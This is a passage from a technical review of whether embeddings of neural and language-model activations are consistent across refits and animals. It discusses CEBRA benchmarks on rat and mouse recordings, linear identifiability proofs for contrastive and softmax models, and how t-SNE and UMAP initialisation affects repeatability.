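The most cited consistency result comes from the four rats, whose recordings Andres Grosmark and György Buzsáki published in 2016. Each rat's recordings cover between 48 and 120 neurons. Schneider and colleagues fitted an embedding to each rat's recordings and compared the embeddings using the position-matched R² described earlier. The table gives the average R² over all pairs of rats and ten runs, with p-values from the supplement.

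| Method | Mean R² between rats | p, compared with CEBRA-Behaviour | p, compared with CEBRA-Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEBRA-Behaviour | 0.943 | – | 0.011 |
| CEBRA-Time | 0.771 | 0.011 | – |
| conv-pi-VAE with labels | 0.747 | 0.002 | 0.999 |
| t-SNE | 0.679 | < 0.0001 | 0.48 |
| autoLFADS | 0.642 | < 0.0001 | 0.11 |
| conv-pi-VAE without labels | 0.531 | < 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| UMAP | 0.411 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

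Conv-pi-VAE is a version of pi-VAE that Schneider and colleagues improved by using ten time bins of input at once, as CEBRA does. In the journal version, they added AutoLFADS to the comparison. It models the spikes as the output of a dynamical system, and its hyperparameters are tuned automatically.

CEBRA-Behaviour is clearly more consistent across animals than every other method. Its lead over conv-pi-VAE with labels matters most to the argument, because both methods are given the rat's position. Access to the label is evidently not enough to produce an R² of 0.94. Without labels, CEBRA's advantage largely disappears. CEBRA-Time uses the same loss and encoder as CEBRA-Behaviour, but it is not significantly more consistent than t-SNE or autoLFADS. So the data do not show that contrastive learning by itself makes embeddings agree across animals.

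The p-values probably look more precise than they are. Four rats give twelve ordered pairs, and each rat appears in six of them, so one unusual rat would affect half of the comparisons. Schneider and colleagues did give the competing methods a reasonable chance. They tried 100 combinations of settings for UMAP and kept the one with the most consistent runs, and they started t-SNE from a PCA layout to make it more repeatable. AutoLFADS, by contrast, tuned its settings to predict spikes well, which may have made it less consistent.

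CEBRA was also more consistent, and less variable, when they repeated the fit on the same rat.

A method could get perfect consistency by discarding most of the information in the recording, so it matters that the embeddings were also informative. A simple nearest-neighbour decoder could locate the rat from CEBRA-Behaviour's embedding with a median error of about 5 centimetres, compared with the 12 centimetres Ding Zhou and Xue-Xin Wei had reported for the original pi-VAE. CEBRA-Behaviour's advantage in decoding is less clear than its advantage in consistency. It decoded significantly better than conv-pi-VAE when both used the simple decoder, but not when conv-pi-VAE used its own, slower decoding method (p = 0.9).

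### Two ways of recording the same brain area

The mouse experiment tests whether an embedding stays consistent when the measuring instrument changes. The Allen Institute had shown mice a 30-second film ten times while recording from their visual cortex. It recorded some mice with Neuropixels probes, electrodes that detect individual spikes, and others with calcium imaging, which uses a microscope to film neurons as they light up when active. The two signals are related but far from interchangeable. When researchers record the same neurons both ways, the best algorithms for inferring spikes from the calcium signal score only about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

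Schneider and colleagues used the film as the label. A vision model called DINO turned each frame into 768 numbers, and CEBRA treated samples as positive pairs if the mice were seeing similar frames. They fitted separate embeddings to the two kinds of recording from the primary visual cortex (V1) and compared them frame by frame. Agreement rose as they included more neurons, from 10 to 1,000, and they concluded that the embedding is highly consistent regardless of recording method. Training one model on both kinds of data increased agreement further.

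They also used consistency to look for differences between brain areas. If CEBRA gave every recording of the same film the same embedding, two different areas would agree as well as two samples from one area. They took 400 neurons per area and recording method, trained CEBRA jointly on data from both methods, and compared V1 with itself and with five other visual areas. V1 agreed better with itself than with the other areas (p = 0.0002). They then repeated the test within a single recording method, using non-overlapping sets of neurons. The difference was significant in three of four cases, and the exception was CEBRA-Behaviour on calcium imaging (p = 0.08).

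This is good evidence that the method does not erase all differences between recordings, but weaker evidence that the areas arrange the film differently. V1 also gave the most accurate decoding of the film. If the other areas had the same arrangement with more noise, they would also agree less with V1 than V1 does with itself.

### The same ring in different dimensions

Because R² is awkward for embeddings with different numbers of dimensions, Schneider and colleagues also compared the shapes of the rat embeddings using persistent cohomology. They took 1,000 points from an embedding and grew a ball around each. As the balls merge, loops and voids appear and later fill in, and the ones that last longest reflect the real shape of the data. The result is a count of connected pieces, loops and voids. A ring has one piece, one loop and no void (1, 1, 0), and the surface of a sphere has one piece,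 no loop and one void (1, 0, 1).

A feature counted only if it lasted longer than the longest-lived features in 500 embeddings trained on shuffled labels. CEBRA's embeddings formed rings at 3, 8 and 16 dimensions. The embeddings trained on shuffled labels formed spheres, as points scattered evenly over the available space would.

Besides counting loops, Schneider and colleagues used the loop to assign every moment an angle. This angle followed the rat's position on the track in embeddings of up to 64 dimensions, which rules out arcs rejoined in the wrong order, an error that counting loops would not reveal.

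One would also expect a ring from the labels alone, because running to one end of a track and back traces a loop in position and direction. CEBRA-Time's ring is more convincing because it was found without labels.

### What later methods report

CEBRA's consistency scores have become a benchmark for other methods. The review *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* (2026) singles out CEBRA's ability to align recordings from different animals even when they have no neurons in common. *Equivariance by Contrast* (2025) introduces another contrastive method and applies CEBRA's run-to-run score to the same rat recordings, with five seeds per model.

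Gosztolai, Peach and colleagues (2025), in *MARBLE*, accept consistency across animals as a goal but object to how CEBRA reaches it. They argue that behavioural labels can introduce a correspondence between animals that the neural data do not contain. Their method describes how neural activity changes from moment to moment around each state of the network, and places similar patterns of change close together. The user has to say which trials took place under the same conditions, but does not supply the animals' positions or movements.

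On the four rats, MARBLE's embeddings agreed better across animals than those of CEBRA-Time but less well than those of CEBRA-Behaviour. They also allowed more accurate decoding of position within an animal. Gosztolai and colleagues consider their own lower consistency score more valuable for discovery than CEBRA-Behaviour's, because it was obtained without using behavioural data. So even people who want consistent embeddings do not always consider the one with the higher score better.

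*Neural Data Needs Semantic Tokenization* (2026) fits CEBRA separately to many recording sessions and finds that a decoder trained on some sessions does not work on another. For the speed at which an animal turned a wheel, the R² was −0.057. This does not contradict CEBRA's consistency, because the consistency score allows a linear transformation between the embeddings and this test did not. A decoder that predicts speed from the first axis would fail on a rotated copy of the same embedding. High consistency therefore does not mean that a decoder can be used across embeddings without first finding the transformation between them, which requires matched samples or labels from both sessions.

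### What the argument needs in artificial networks

The result from the rats is persuasive because the rats had different brains and the electrodes recorded different neurons, so the embeddings could easily have disagreed. Refitting an encoder to the same activations of the same language model with a new seed is a much weaker test, closer to repeating the fit on a single rat. The nearest equivalent of a second rat is a separately trained model. Researchers could also copy the test that used non-overlapping sets of mouse neurons, by fitting one embedding to half of a layer's units and another to the other half. This would take little effort, because they can record every unit in an artificial network.

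The positive pairs also have to suit the data. A rat can't move far in a quarter of a second, so samples close in time are similar. In a text, the next word may be a comma or start a new topic, and the activations may change abruptly. Harrasse and colleagues used neighbouring sentences of a model's reasoning as positives, which assumes that what they wanted to find changes slowly from one sentence to the next. If it doesn't, CEBRA-Time's loss pushes the encoder towards other things that do change slowly, such as the general subject of the text, and refits might agree very well about those.

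Schneider and colleagues need stronger assumptions to show that an embedding recovers the true hidden causes than to show that two fits will agree. Different causes must never produce identical activity. For CEBRA-Time, the causes must also be spread evenly over their possible values and change over time in a way that matches the chosen similarity measure. A rat running laps covers its track fairly evenly, but ordinary text covers topics and styles very unevenly. Researchers can partly fix this by choosing the text.

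The number of dimensions needed is another difference. Position and direction on a track fit on a ring, so three dimensions are enough. The result from Sarfati and colleagues implies that a three-dimensional embedding of GPT-2 medium leaves out most of what the model uses. Agreement between refits would then show, at best, that they leave out the same things.

Finally, the networks have to solve the task in the same way. Gosztolai and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which process their input step by step, to report whether a stimulus had appeared both before and after a delay. Depending on their random starting weights, the networks arrived at one of two solutions. In one, separate groups of neurons specialised in each of two stimuli, and in the other, the neurons handled both. No continuous transformation can turn the activity patterns of one solution into those of the other.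 An accurate method should therefore produce different embeddings for networks with different solutions, and if the embeddings looked alike, the method would have missed a real difference.

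## The theorem behind that view: linear identifiability

Schneider and colleagues also had a theoretical reason to expect consistent embeddings. If two contrastive encoders both reach the lowest possible loss on the same data, and a few other conditions hold, their embeddings must be linear transformations of each other. This property is called linear identifiability. When the conditions hold, R² between runs should be high, so a low R² means that at least one condition failed.

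### From hidden sources to matching embeddings

The idea comes from independent component analysis (ICA), a family of methods for separating mixed signals. For example, several microphones might record several people talking at once, with each recording a weighted sum of the voices. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that one can recover the voices from the recordings alone, apart from their order and loudness, if they are statistically independent and at most one follows a normal distribution. This stops working when the mixing is nonlinear. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that for any two signals, one can construct a function of both that is independent of the first. Independence alone therefore can't distinguish an original voice from a recording that mixes several.

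*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) gets around this with an auxiliary variable u, which is extra information about each sample, such as the time, the recent past of the signal or a class label. The hidden sources must depend on u but be independent of one another once u is known. A network learns to distinguish real pairs (x, u) from pairs in which the values of u have been shuffled. To do this well, it has to learn how u changes the distribution of the sources. If those distributions belong to an exponential family, such as the normal distribution, the learned features match fixed functions of the sources up to a linear transformation. This also requires u to take enough values, with varied enough effects, that a certain matrix is invertible. CEBRA's labels are auxiliary variables in this sense.

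Hyvärinen and colleagues warn that computing the label u from x itself breaks the assumption of independence. A researcher would make this mistake by clustering activations and then using the cluster numbers as labels.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, compared the embeddings of two trained networks with each other, rather than comparing one network's embedding with the true hidden sources of the data. This comparison needs much weaker assumptions, and it is the same one used in a consistency score.

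### The models it covers

The theorem is about models that compute the probability of an output y for an input x as

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_w exp(f(x)·g(w))

where the sum runs over all possible outputs w. The function f turns the input into an embedding of M numbers, and g assigns each output a vector of the same length. Both can be neural networks of any design, because only their dot product enters the formula.

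Many familiar models have this form. In GPT-2, x is the text so far, f(x) is the activation vector just before the final linear layer, and g(y) is the row of that layer's weights for token y. In an image classifier, y is a class. In contrastive learning, y is the partner sample, g is the encoder applied to partners, and the sum runs over the candidates in the batch.

The theorem can apply to activation embeddings in two places. A language model is itself a model of this kind, so the theorem bears on what happens to its last layer when someone retrains it. A contrastive encoder fitted to that model's activations is also a model of this kind, with the recorded activation vector as x, so the theorem also bears on what happens when someone refits the encoder.

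### The proof

Suppose two models, (f, g) and (f′, g′), both have M dimensions and give exactly the same probabilities for every x and y. (The prime marks the second model here, whereas in the description of CEBRA above it marked the encoder for the partner sample.) Nielsen and colleagues' version of the proof compares all the other labels with one label, y₀, called the pivot.

1. Divide the probability of a label y by that of the pivot and take the logarithm. The denominator is the same for both labels and cancels, which leaves log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)). Write g₀(y) for the difference g(y) − g(y₀).

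2. The left-hand side is the same for both models, so the right-hand sides must be equal too: f(x)·g₀(y) = f′(x)·g₀′(y).

3. This is one equation for each label. Choose M labels other than the pivot, make their vectors g₀(y) the columns of an M × M matrix L, and do the same for the second model to get L′. The M equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).

4. If L is invertible, solve for f(x). The result is f(x) = A f′(x), with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ.

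A does not depend on x, so the same matrix works for every input. If the embeddings f(x) span all M dimensions, A is invertible, because a non-invertible matrix would confine them to fewer dimensions. The output vectors transform by the inverse transpose, g₀(y) = (Aᵀ)⁻¹g₀′(y), which keeps the dot products the same.

This works because each side of the equation in step 3 is a list of log-odds, which measure how much more likely each label is than the pivot. An embedding in such a model is this list after a fixed linear transformation. Two models with the same probabilities have the same list, so their embeddings can differ only in the transformation.

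For example, take two dimensions and three labels. The first model has g₀(y₁) = (1, 0) and g₀(y₂) = (0, 1), and the second has g₀′(y₁) = (2, 0) and g₀′(y₂) = (1, 1). For some input, both models give y₀, y₁ and y₂ the probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The log-odds of y₁ and y₂ relative to y₀ are then log 2 = 0.69 and log 7 = 1.95. Only the embedding (0.69, 1.95) produces these log-odds in the first model, and only (0.35, 1.60) does in the second. For any other input, if the second model's embedding is (a, b), the first model's is (2a, a + b).

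Many classifiers also add a bias to each label's score. The two embeddings can then also differ by a shift, which gives the relation z′ = Az + b from the first section.

The two networks may have completely different weights. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function, and the theorem concerns only the function. It also doesn't cover what caused the data. Two models with the same wrong probabilities would still have linearly related embeddings.

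### Carrying it over to contrastive learning

A contrastive encoder is not usually trained to output probabilities for their own sake, so one has to work out what its loss rewards. Let p(y|x) be the density of positive partners for a reference x, q(y|x) the density of negatives, and ψ(x, y) the similarity that the encoder assigns to the pair. With many negatives, and after subtracting the constant log n, the loss for a single reference is

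log ∫ q(y|x) exp ψ(x, y) dy − ∫ p(y|x) ψ(x, y) dy

Raising the similarity at one particular y by a little increases the first term in proportion to q(y|x) exp ψ(x, y) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the integral inside the logarithm. It lowers the rest of the loss in proportion to p(y|x). At the optimum the two effects balance, so

ψ(x, y) = log [p(y|x) / q(y|x)] + log Z(x)

The section on CEBRA gave this result in words. A partner that is ten times as common among the positives as among the negatives should have a similarity 2.3 higher than one that is equally common in both. The term log Z(x) can take any value, because adding the same number to all of a reference's similarities does not change the loss. Schneider and colleagues prove that the loss is convex in ψ, so every minimum has this form. But the loss is not convex in the encoder's weights, so training can still get stuck before reaching such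 a minimum.

If two fits both reach the optimum and each uses a dot product as its similarity, we can choose one partner y₀ as the pivot and subtract its similarity from the others. The free term depends only on x, so it cancels just as the denominator did before. This leaves the same log ratio in both fits, and steps 2 to 4 again give f(x) = A f′(x).

Schneider and colleagues extend this to recordings that share no coordinates, as needed to compare animals or separately trained networks. Suppose the same hidden causes, such as a rat's position, produce activity in two brains, and that in each brain different causes always produce different activity. The ratio of positive to negative density for a pair of activity patterns then equals the ratio for the pair of causes behind them, regardless of how each brain turns causes into activity. Two optimal encoders therefore agree up to a linear map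 once their samples are matched by cause. This result also assumes that the causes and the way they change are distributed identically in both recordings.

### What sharing one encoder changes

CEBRA's single-recording models and the contrastive loss in the first section use the same network for both members of a pair. This restricts A much further.

With two encoders, a fit can stretch the reference embedding along some axis and shrink the partner embedding along the same axis, and no dot product changes. With one encoder, the two embeddings are the same object and cannot do both. In symbols, the differences between partners have to satisfy f(y) − f(y₀) = A(f′(y) − f′(y₀)), because f is now also the partner encoder. By the proof above they also have to change by (Aᵀ)⁻¹. If the differences extend in all M dimensions, A must equal (Aᵀ)⁻¹, or AᵀA = I. The matrices with this property are exactly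 the rotations and reflections. (If the two fits use different temperatures, a uniform scaling comes on top.)

A similar result holds when the similarity is the negative distance between two embeddings instead of their dot product. Two optimal fits then have the same distances between all samples, so they can differ only by a rotation, a reflection and a shift. The Procrustes correlation is therefore the score that fits the theory for a shared encoder.

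But a single encoder is also less able to reach the optimum. The dot product of two embeddings is the same in either order, but many pairing rules depend on the order. In CEBRA-Time, the positive always comes later than the reference. When a rat is running right, a reference at 0.80 metres may have its positive at 0.90 metres, but a reference at 0.90 metres will not have its positive at 0.80. The ideal similarity therefore depends on the order, and a single encoder cannot produce it. The supplement to CEBRA covers such constant offsets, but with two separate encoders. So CEBRA-Time's runs may well agree, but the theorem does not strictly explain why. The same problem arises when each sentence of a text is paired with the next one.

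### The diversity condition

Step 4 of the proof requires the matrix L to be invertible, which is the diversity condition. The usual form of this condition also requires the embeddings themselves to span all M dimensions.

In a classifier with three labels and an eight-dimensional embedding, subtracting the pivot leaves only two vectors, g₀(y₁) and g₀(y₂). The probabilities depend only on the embedding's inner products with these two vectors. The embedding's components in the six directions orthogonal to both can therefore be any function of the input without changing the probabilities. If all eight directions have the same variance and the six free ones are unrelated between two fits, the R² between the fits is 0.25, even if both models are perfect.

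A classifier with K labels can meet the condition only if K is at least M + 1, and many classifiers have fewer labels than that. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, has 2,048 numbers before its last layer but only 1,000 classes in its standard training on ImageNet, so at least 1,049 directions are free. Language models meet this requirement more easily. The medium version of GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and 1,024 dimensions. Roeder and colleagues add that when there are enough labels, random starting weights practically always satisfy the condition, because random vectors almost never fall into a smaller subspace.

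In contrastive learning, the partners, usually thousands of them, take the place of the labels. Their embeddings must vary in enough directions. Schneider and colleagues give a condition on the data that ensures this. When the reference's hidden causes change, the distribution of its positives must change relative to that of the negatives, in as many independent ways as there are causes. If the user makes CEBRA ignore a factor, the number of independent ways falls by one, as it should. An embedding with more dimensions than the causes can fill has unused directions, much like the classifier with three labels.

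### Models without diversity, or of different sizes

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) works out how much of the theorem still holds when the diversity condition fails or the two models have different numbers of dimensions. It covers next-token predictors, but the argument uses only the formula for p(y|x).

Only part of an embedding affects the probabilities. Suppose the embeddings of a three-dimensional model vary only along the first and second axes, and its output vectors g₀(y) only along the first and third. Their dot product then depends only on the first axis. Marconato and colleagues call the number of dimensions that affect the probabilities, here one, the model's effective complexity. They prove that two models give the same probabilities if and only if an invertible linear map relates the parts of their embeddings that affect the probabilities, and a matching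 map relates the corresponding parts of their output vectors. The remaining parts can differ arbitrarily, so the two models must have the same effective complexity but can have different total numbers of dimensions.

The three-label classifier's eight-dimensional embedding therefore shares a two-dimensional part with the two-dimensional embedding of another classifier that gives the same probabilities. A regression on the raw embeddings would give an R² of 1 when predicting the smaller embedding from the larger, but the reverse might give only 0.25. To check whether this disagreement matters, one can project each embedding onto the subspace that its output vectors span, then repeat the regression. If the R² rises to 1, the models disagreed only in directions that neither uses for its predictions.

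The result also affects what researchers can infer from an embedding. In many language models, the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is nearly parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues show that, in the part of the vectors that affects the model's probabilities, the two differences are parallel exactly when the log-odds of one pair of words are proportional to the log-odds of the other in every context. This condition depends only on the probabilities, so if it holds in one model, it holds in every model with the same probabilities. Outside that part, the differences can be parallel in one model and not in another.

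### What one has to assume, and what one can check

| Condition | How it can fail | Can an analyst check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Same data distribution and same pairing rule | The second fit uses other text, other labels or another time offset | Yes for refits on one set of activations; only in part across source models |
| Global optimum | Training stops early or settles in a poor solution | Not directly |
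| Enough capacity | No dot product in M dimensions gives the right probabilities | In part, by testing whether a larger encoder or more dimensions lower the loss |
| Diversity | The output vectors or the embeddings fill fewer than M dimensions | Yes, from the singular values of the two sets of vectors |

The proof requires only the last condition and equal probabilities. The first three conditions ensure that the probabilities are equal. An analyst with two fitted models can skip those three and compare the probabilities directly, as Schneider and colleagues point out. For contrastive encoders, this means choosing a pivot partner y₀, computing ψ(x, y) − ψ(x, y₀) for the same samples in both models, and checking whether the values match.

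The theorem applies only when two models' probabilities match exactly, and equal losses do not guarantee that. Suppose one classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.9 on the first half of the data and 0.6 on the second, and another does the reverse. Their average losses are identical, but their probabilities differ on every input. A close match is not enough either. Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can be arbitrarily close by the usual measure and still have embeddings that no linear map relates (discussed in a later section).

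Capacity is the condition most likely to fail in principle. Marconato and colleagues note that the formula for p(y|x) gives every possible text a probability above zero, but some strings never occur in real text. No model of this form can match the distribution of real text exactly, whatever its size. Contrastive learning with categories as labels has the same problem. If positives always come from the reference's own category, the ideal similarity to any sample from another category is log 0, or minus infinity. Training can keep pushing the categories apart, or push them as far apart as the sphere allows, but the optimum that the proof assumes does not exist.

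### Embedding methods outside the theorem

The theorem does not cover several of the methods researchers use most. PCA, t-SNE and UMAP do not compute probabilities from dot products between embeddings and output vectors. The theorem also does not cover plain autoencoders, because their decoders can be any function of the embedding. Nelson and colleagues' result for autoencoders is therefore separate.

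The theorem does not cover CEBRA when users replace the dot product with a similarity that is itself a trained network, which its software allows. The older results of Hyvärinen and colleagues then apply. Under their assumptions, each coordinate is recovered separately, but the order may change and each coordinate may be stretched nonlinearly. Two perfect fits could therefore have an R² well below 1.

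Even in a model of the right form, the theorem applies only to the vector that enters the dot product. Many contrastive image models have a few extra layers at the end, which practitioners remove after training because the layer before them works better for other tasks. The theorem covers the output of these removed layers. In a language model, it covers the last layer but not the intermediate layers, which most activation embeddings come from.

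### When the shared embedding is also the true one

Agreement between two fits is more interesting if both also match the real causes of the data. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) proved that they do, under stronger assumptions, in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*. Steffen Schneider, first author on the CEBRA papers, was a co-author.

The theorem assumes that the causes z are points spread evenly over a sphere and that different causes always produce different data. It also assumes that the density of positive partners z̃ for a given z is proportional to exp(κ z·z̃), where κ sets how tightly the partners cluster around z. Under these assumptions, an encoder that has the right number of dimensions and minimises the contrastive loss recovers the causes up to a rotation or reflection and a uniform scaling.

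This follows from the theorem on consistency. Negatives spread evenly over the sphere have constant density, so the ideal similarity is already a dot product, κ z·z̃, plus a constant. The true causes, suitably scaled, are therefore an optimal embedding, and any other optimal embedding with a shared encoder must be a rotation or reflection of them. The extra assumptions all serve to place the true data-generating process in the model family. If they are wrong, optimal fits may still agree with one another, but on something other than the causes.

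In simulations, the result held up well when some of the assumptions were wrong. Zimmermann and colleagues drew ten-dimensional causes, passed them through a random neural network, and trained an encoder on the output. When all assumptions were met, a linear regression from the embedding to the causes had an R² of 99.4%, compared with 67% from the raw data. The R² stayed between 98.1% and 99.9% with the wrong density for the positive partners, an uneven distribution of causes, or a space other than a sphere. It dropped sharply when the causes as a whole were more tightly concentrated than the positive partners around a reference. Random negatives are then as close to the reference as positives are, so the encoder has little to learn from. This could happen with activations from text on a single narrow topic.

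The supplement contains a different recovery result for CEBRA-Behaviour. If the pairing follows a label whose distribution suits the similarity measure, and the activity determines the label, then the optimal embedding is a linear transformation of the label and discards everything else that the activity encodes. Optimal fits therefore agree because they all recover the label that the researcher supplied.

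*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) proves that ordinary classifiers can recover the causes of their data, under certain assumptions. In the paper's model of the data, each class has a centre v on a sphere, and the causes z of an image from that class scatter around the centre with density proportional to exp(κ v·z). If the classes are equally common, their log-odds given the causes are linear in z, so the true log-odds again have the same form as the classifier's. A classifier that minimises the usual cross-entropy loss then recovers z up to a linear transformation, provided there are enough classes and their centres point in enough directions, which is the diversity condition applied to the process that generates the data.

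Their simulations gave less favourable results than those of Zimmermann and colleagues. With 1,000 samples, 100 classes and five-dimensional causes, the R² was 99.8%. It fell to 97.2% with ten dimensions and to 82.1% with twenty. When the causes clustered five times as tightly around the class centres, it was only 65.5%, even though the theorem's assumptions still held. A guarantee about the optimum can therefore be much less useful when the sample is limited.

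The evidence from real photographs is indirect because nobody knows their true causes. Reizinger and colleagues used human annotators' labels as stand-ins and found that linear decoders could predict most of the labels better than chance from networks trained on ImageNet. Some labels, such as whether a picture was unusually dark or bright, were also decodable from untrained networks.

Artificial images allow a better test, because the factors that generated them are known. On dSprites, a set of simple shapes at various positions and sizes, Reizinger and colleagues trained a network to classify the shape, then decoded its horizontal position from the 512-dimensional embedding with a correlation of 0.99. They count this as support for their theory. But dSprites has only three shapes, and three labels fix at most two directions of an embedding, so the theorem cannot explain why the position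 was preserved. Position can also be decoded from the raw pixels with a correlation of 0.92, which suggests a simpler explanation, that it was easy to read from the start and nothing in training pushed the network to discard it.

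## The view that agreement shows repeatability and not correctness

Two fits can agree under much weaker assumptions than they need to recover the true causes of the data. Some researchers conclude that consistency is necessary for a trustworthy embedding but far from sufficient. Schneider and colleagues would partly agree, since they treat whether two models agree and whether they find the true causes as separate questions. The dispute is about how much a high consistency score should raise confidence in an embedding.

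### Consistent and consistently correct

Nelson and colleagues gave the two properties separate names. Consider all the fits that reach the lowest possible loss on some kind of data. The method is statistically identifiable if, for any two of these fits, f and f′, some simple transformation h, such as a rotation, makes them match:

‖f − h∘f′‖ ≤ ε

Here h∘f′ means applying f′ and then h, the bars stand for the largest distance between the two embeddings of any sample, and ε is a tolerance. The method is structurally identifiable if every such fit matches one particular target u, a hidden cause of the data:

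‖h∘f − u‖ ≤ ε

In the first case the representations are consistent, and in the second, as Nelson and colleagues put it, they are consistently "correct". The first idea comes from statisticians, who ask whether data determine a model's parameters, and the second from economists, including Tjalling Koopmans and Olav Reiersøl in a 1950 paper, who asked whether data determine the real structure that produced them. Linear ICA blurs the distinction because nearly all its uniqueness results assume that independent sources produced the data, in which case the unique answer is also the right one.

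Correctness implies consistency because two embeddings close to the same target must be close to each other. If two embeddings, suitably transformed, each lie within δ of the target u, they lie within 2δ of each other. Comparing the original embeddings requires undoing one of the transformations, which may stretch the gap by a factor C, so the bound becomes 2Cδ, with C equal to 1 for rotations.

The same argument works for R². Suppose two one-dimensional embeddings each have an R² of 0.9 with the true cause. Each then has a correlation of 0.949 with it, which is the cosine of 18.4 degrees. The two embeddings can be at most 36.9 degrees apart, so their R² with each other is at least 0.64. If it is lower, at least one of the embeddings must have an R² below 0.9 with the true cause.

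Repeated analyses can agree with each other and still give the wrong answer. Nelson and colleagues give the example of fitting a straight line to data that follow a curve. Suppose y = x², with x spread evenly between −1 and 1. With enough data, every fit returns the flat line y = 1/3. Anyone who repeats the analysis will conclude that x has no effect on y, although x determines y completely. The fits correctly recover the straight line closest to the curve, but the researcher wanted to know whether x affects y.

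A simple model of the errors shows why repeating a fit can't reveal this kind of mistake. After alignment, write the embedding that run r gives to a sample as

z_r = u + b + e_r

where u is the correct embedding, b is an error that all runs share, and e_r is an error specific to run r. The difference between runs r and s is e_r − e_s, and b has dropped out. If the specific errors are independent and have an average squared size of σ², the average squared difference between two runs is 2σ², however large b is. Each run's average squared distance from the truth is |b|² + σ². Averaging many runs, as Schneider and colleagues did for the monkey recordings, reduces σ² but leaves b as it was.

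### Agreement that the method guarantees

Repeated PCA fits on the same data always agree, even if the data are pure noise. They also agree if the axes reflect a quirk of the model. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, compared three open language models and found that a single coordinate of the residual stream held 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B and 32% in Llama-3.1-8B, while the largest share in OLMo-3 was 1.4%. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the leading PCA axis would largely follow that one coordinate every time, whatever else the activations contained.

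A harder test is to fit the axes separately to two halves of the data and use each set to embed the same new samples. Noise fails this test. If it varies equally in 1,024 directions, the two three-dimensional embeddings will have an R² of only about 3/1,024, or 0.003. The outsized coordinate would pass because it is a stable property of the model, even if it is unrelated to the researcher's question.

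t-SNE and UMAP can owe their repeatability to the layout they start from. In 2019, Etienne Becht and colleagues argued that UMAP preserves the large-scale structure of single-cell data better than t-SNE and is more consistent across runs. Kobak and Linderman (2021), in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, traced both advantages to a default setting. The UMAP software started from Laplacian eigenmaps, a method that arranges points according to a graph of their neighbours, while the t-SNE software started from random positions.

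Kobak and Linderman ran both algorithms with both kinds of start on Becht's three datasets, which each contain between 320,000 and 820,000 cells. To measure repeatability, they embedded random subsamples of 200,000 cells and correlated the coordinates with those from the full dataset. To measure distance preservation, they correlated the distances between cells in the embedding with the original distances. Each table entry gives repeatability first and distance preservation second.

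| Method and start | Samusik data | Wong data | Han data |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMAP, Laplacian eigenmaps | 0.94 / 0.70 | 0.98 / 0.57 | 0.49 / 0.30 |
| UMAP, random | 0.24 / 0.41 | 0.21 / 0.38 | 0.22 / 0.14 |
| t-SNE, PCA | 0.95 / 0.59 | 0.98 / 0.66 | 0.92 / 0.28 |
| t-SNE, random | 0.29 / 0.32 | 0.33 / 0.36 | 0.06 / 0.18 |

On the Han data, an atlas of mouse cells, starting t-SNE from PCA raised its repeatability from 0.06 to 0.92, but raised the correlation of distances only from 0.18 to 0.28. PCA gives almost the same layout for a large subsample as for the full dataset, and t-SNE mostly rearranges neighbours, so it largely keeps the overall layout. A run that stopped before its first step would return the PCA layout and be highly repeatable.

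The informed starts also made the embeddings more faithful. The correlation of distances rose in all six comparisons. When Kobak and Linderman embedded 7,000 points from a slightly noisy circle, random starts produced a knot with t-SNE and a torn tangle with UMAP, while informed starts recovered the circle. But repeatability usually improved much more than faithfulness, so one can't be inferred from the other.

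Starting from PCA could impose false structure on the embedding. Kobak and Berens discussed this concern in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics* (2019) and replied that a random start is worse, because the arrangement of clusters then often depends on the seed. This is a good reason to use an informed start, but changing the seed won't reveal the arbitrary features that a fixed start introduces. Large-scale errors in the PCA layout may appear in every refit, so it makes sense to try a second informed start too.

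### Biases that refits share

Suppose that a model's activations represent the day of the week and the hour of the day each as a circle, so that together they form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. CEBRA's three-dimensional embeddings lie on an ordinary sphere, and no continuous map can place a torus on that sphere without merging some of its points. Every refit must therefore merge some combinations of day and hour. If the day affects the activations more strongly, all refits may preserve the day and compress the hour, in which case they will agree very well. Comparing more seeds would not reveal the problem. Adding a fourth dimension would solve it, because a torus fits on the sphere in four dimensions without merging any points.

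The architecture can have a similar effect. CEBRA's encoder for the rat data receives ten time bins, or a quarter of a second, so no run can find a pattern that is visible only over a longer period. The shared rule for choosing pairs also influences the result. All CEBRA-Time runs with the same time offset favour whatever changes slowly over that interval, and all CEBRA-Behaviour runs favour whatever varies with the labels (a later section covers how much agreement the labels produce by themselves).

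Agreement is more informative if the refits differ in these respects. For example, if a contrastive encoder and an autoencoder both produce a ring with the samples in the same order, the pairing rule is probably not responsible, because the autoencoder doesn't use one. But the two models could still share another flaw, such as having too few dimensions.

Another safeguard is a positive control, a case in which the right answer is known. Reblitz-Richardson describes a test of whether a given direction lies in the part of OLMo-3's activation space that represents moral content. At the token where the model decides whether to refuse a request, directions known to represent moral content scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the 0.557 cut-off that only 5% of random directions exceeded. A low score for a new direction would therefore have been uninformative, however many times someone repeated the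 measurement. The example comes from a single research programme, but researchers can easily run a similar check by adding a known ring to some activations and testing whether the whole procedure recovers it.

### Choosing settings by their consistency

In the comparison across rats, Schneider and colleagues chose parameters to optimise average consistency and then reported the consistency of the result, so the scores are probably somewhat too high. The ranking of the methods is more trustworthy than the scores because they also tuned conv-pi-VAE, t-SNE and UMAP for consistency.

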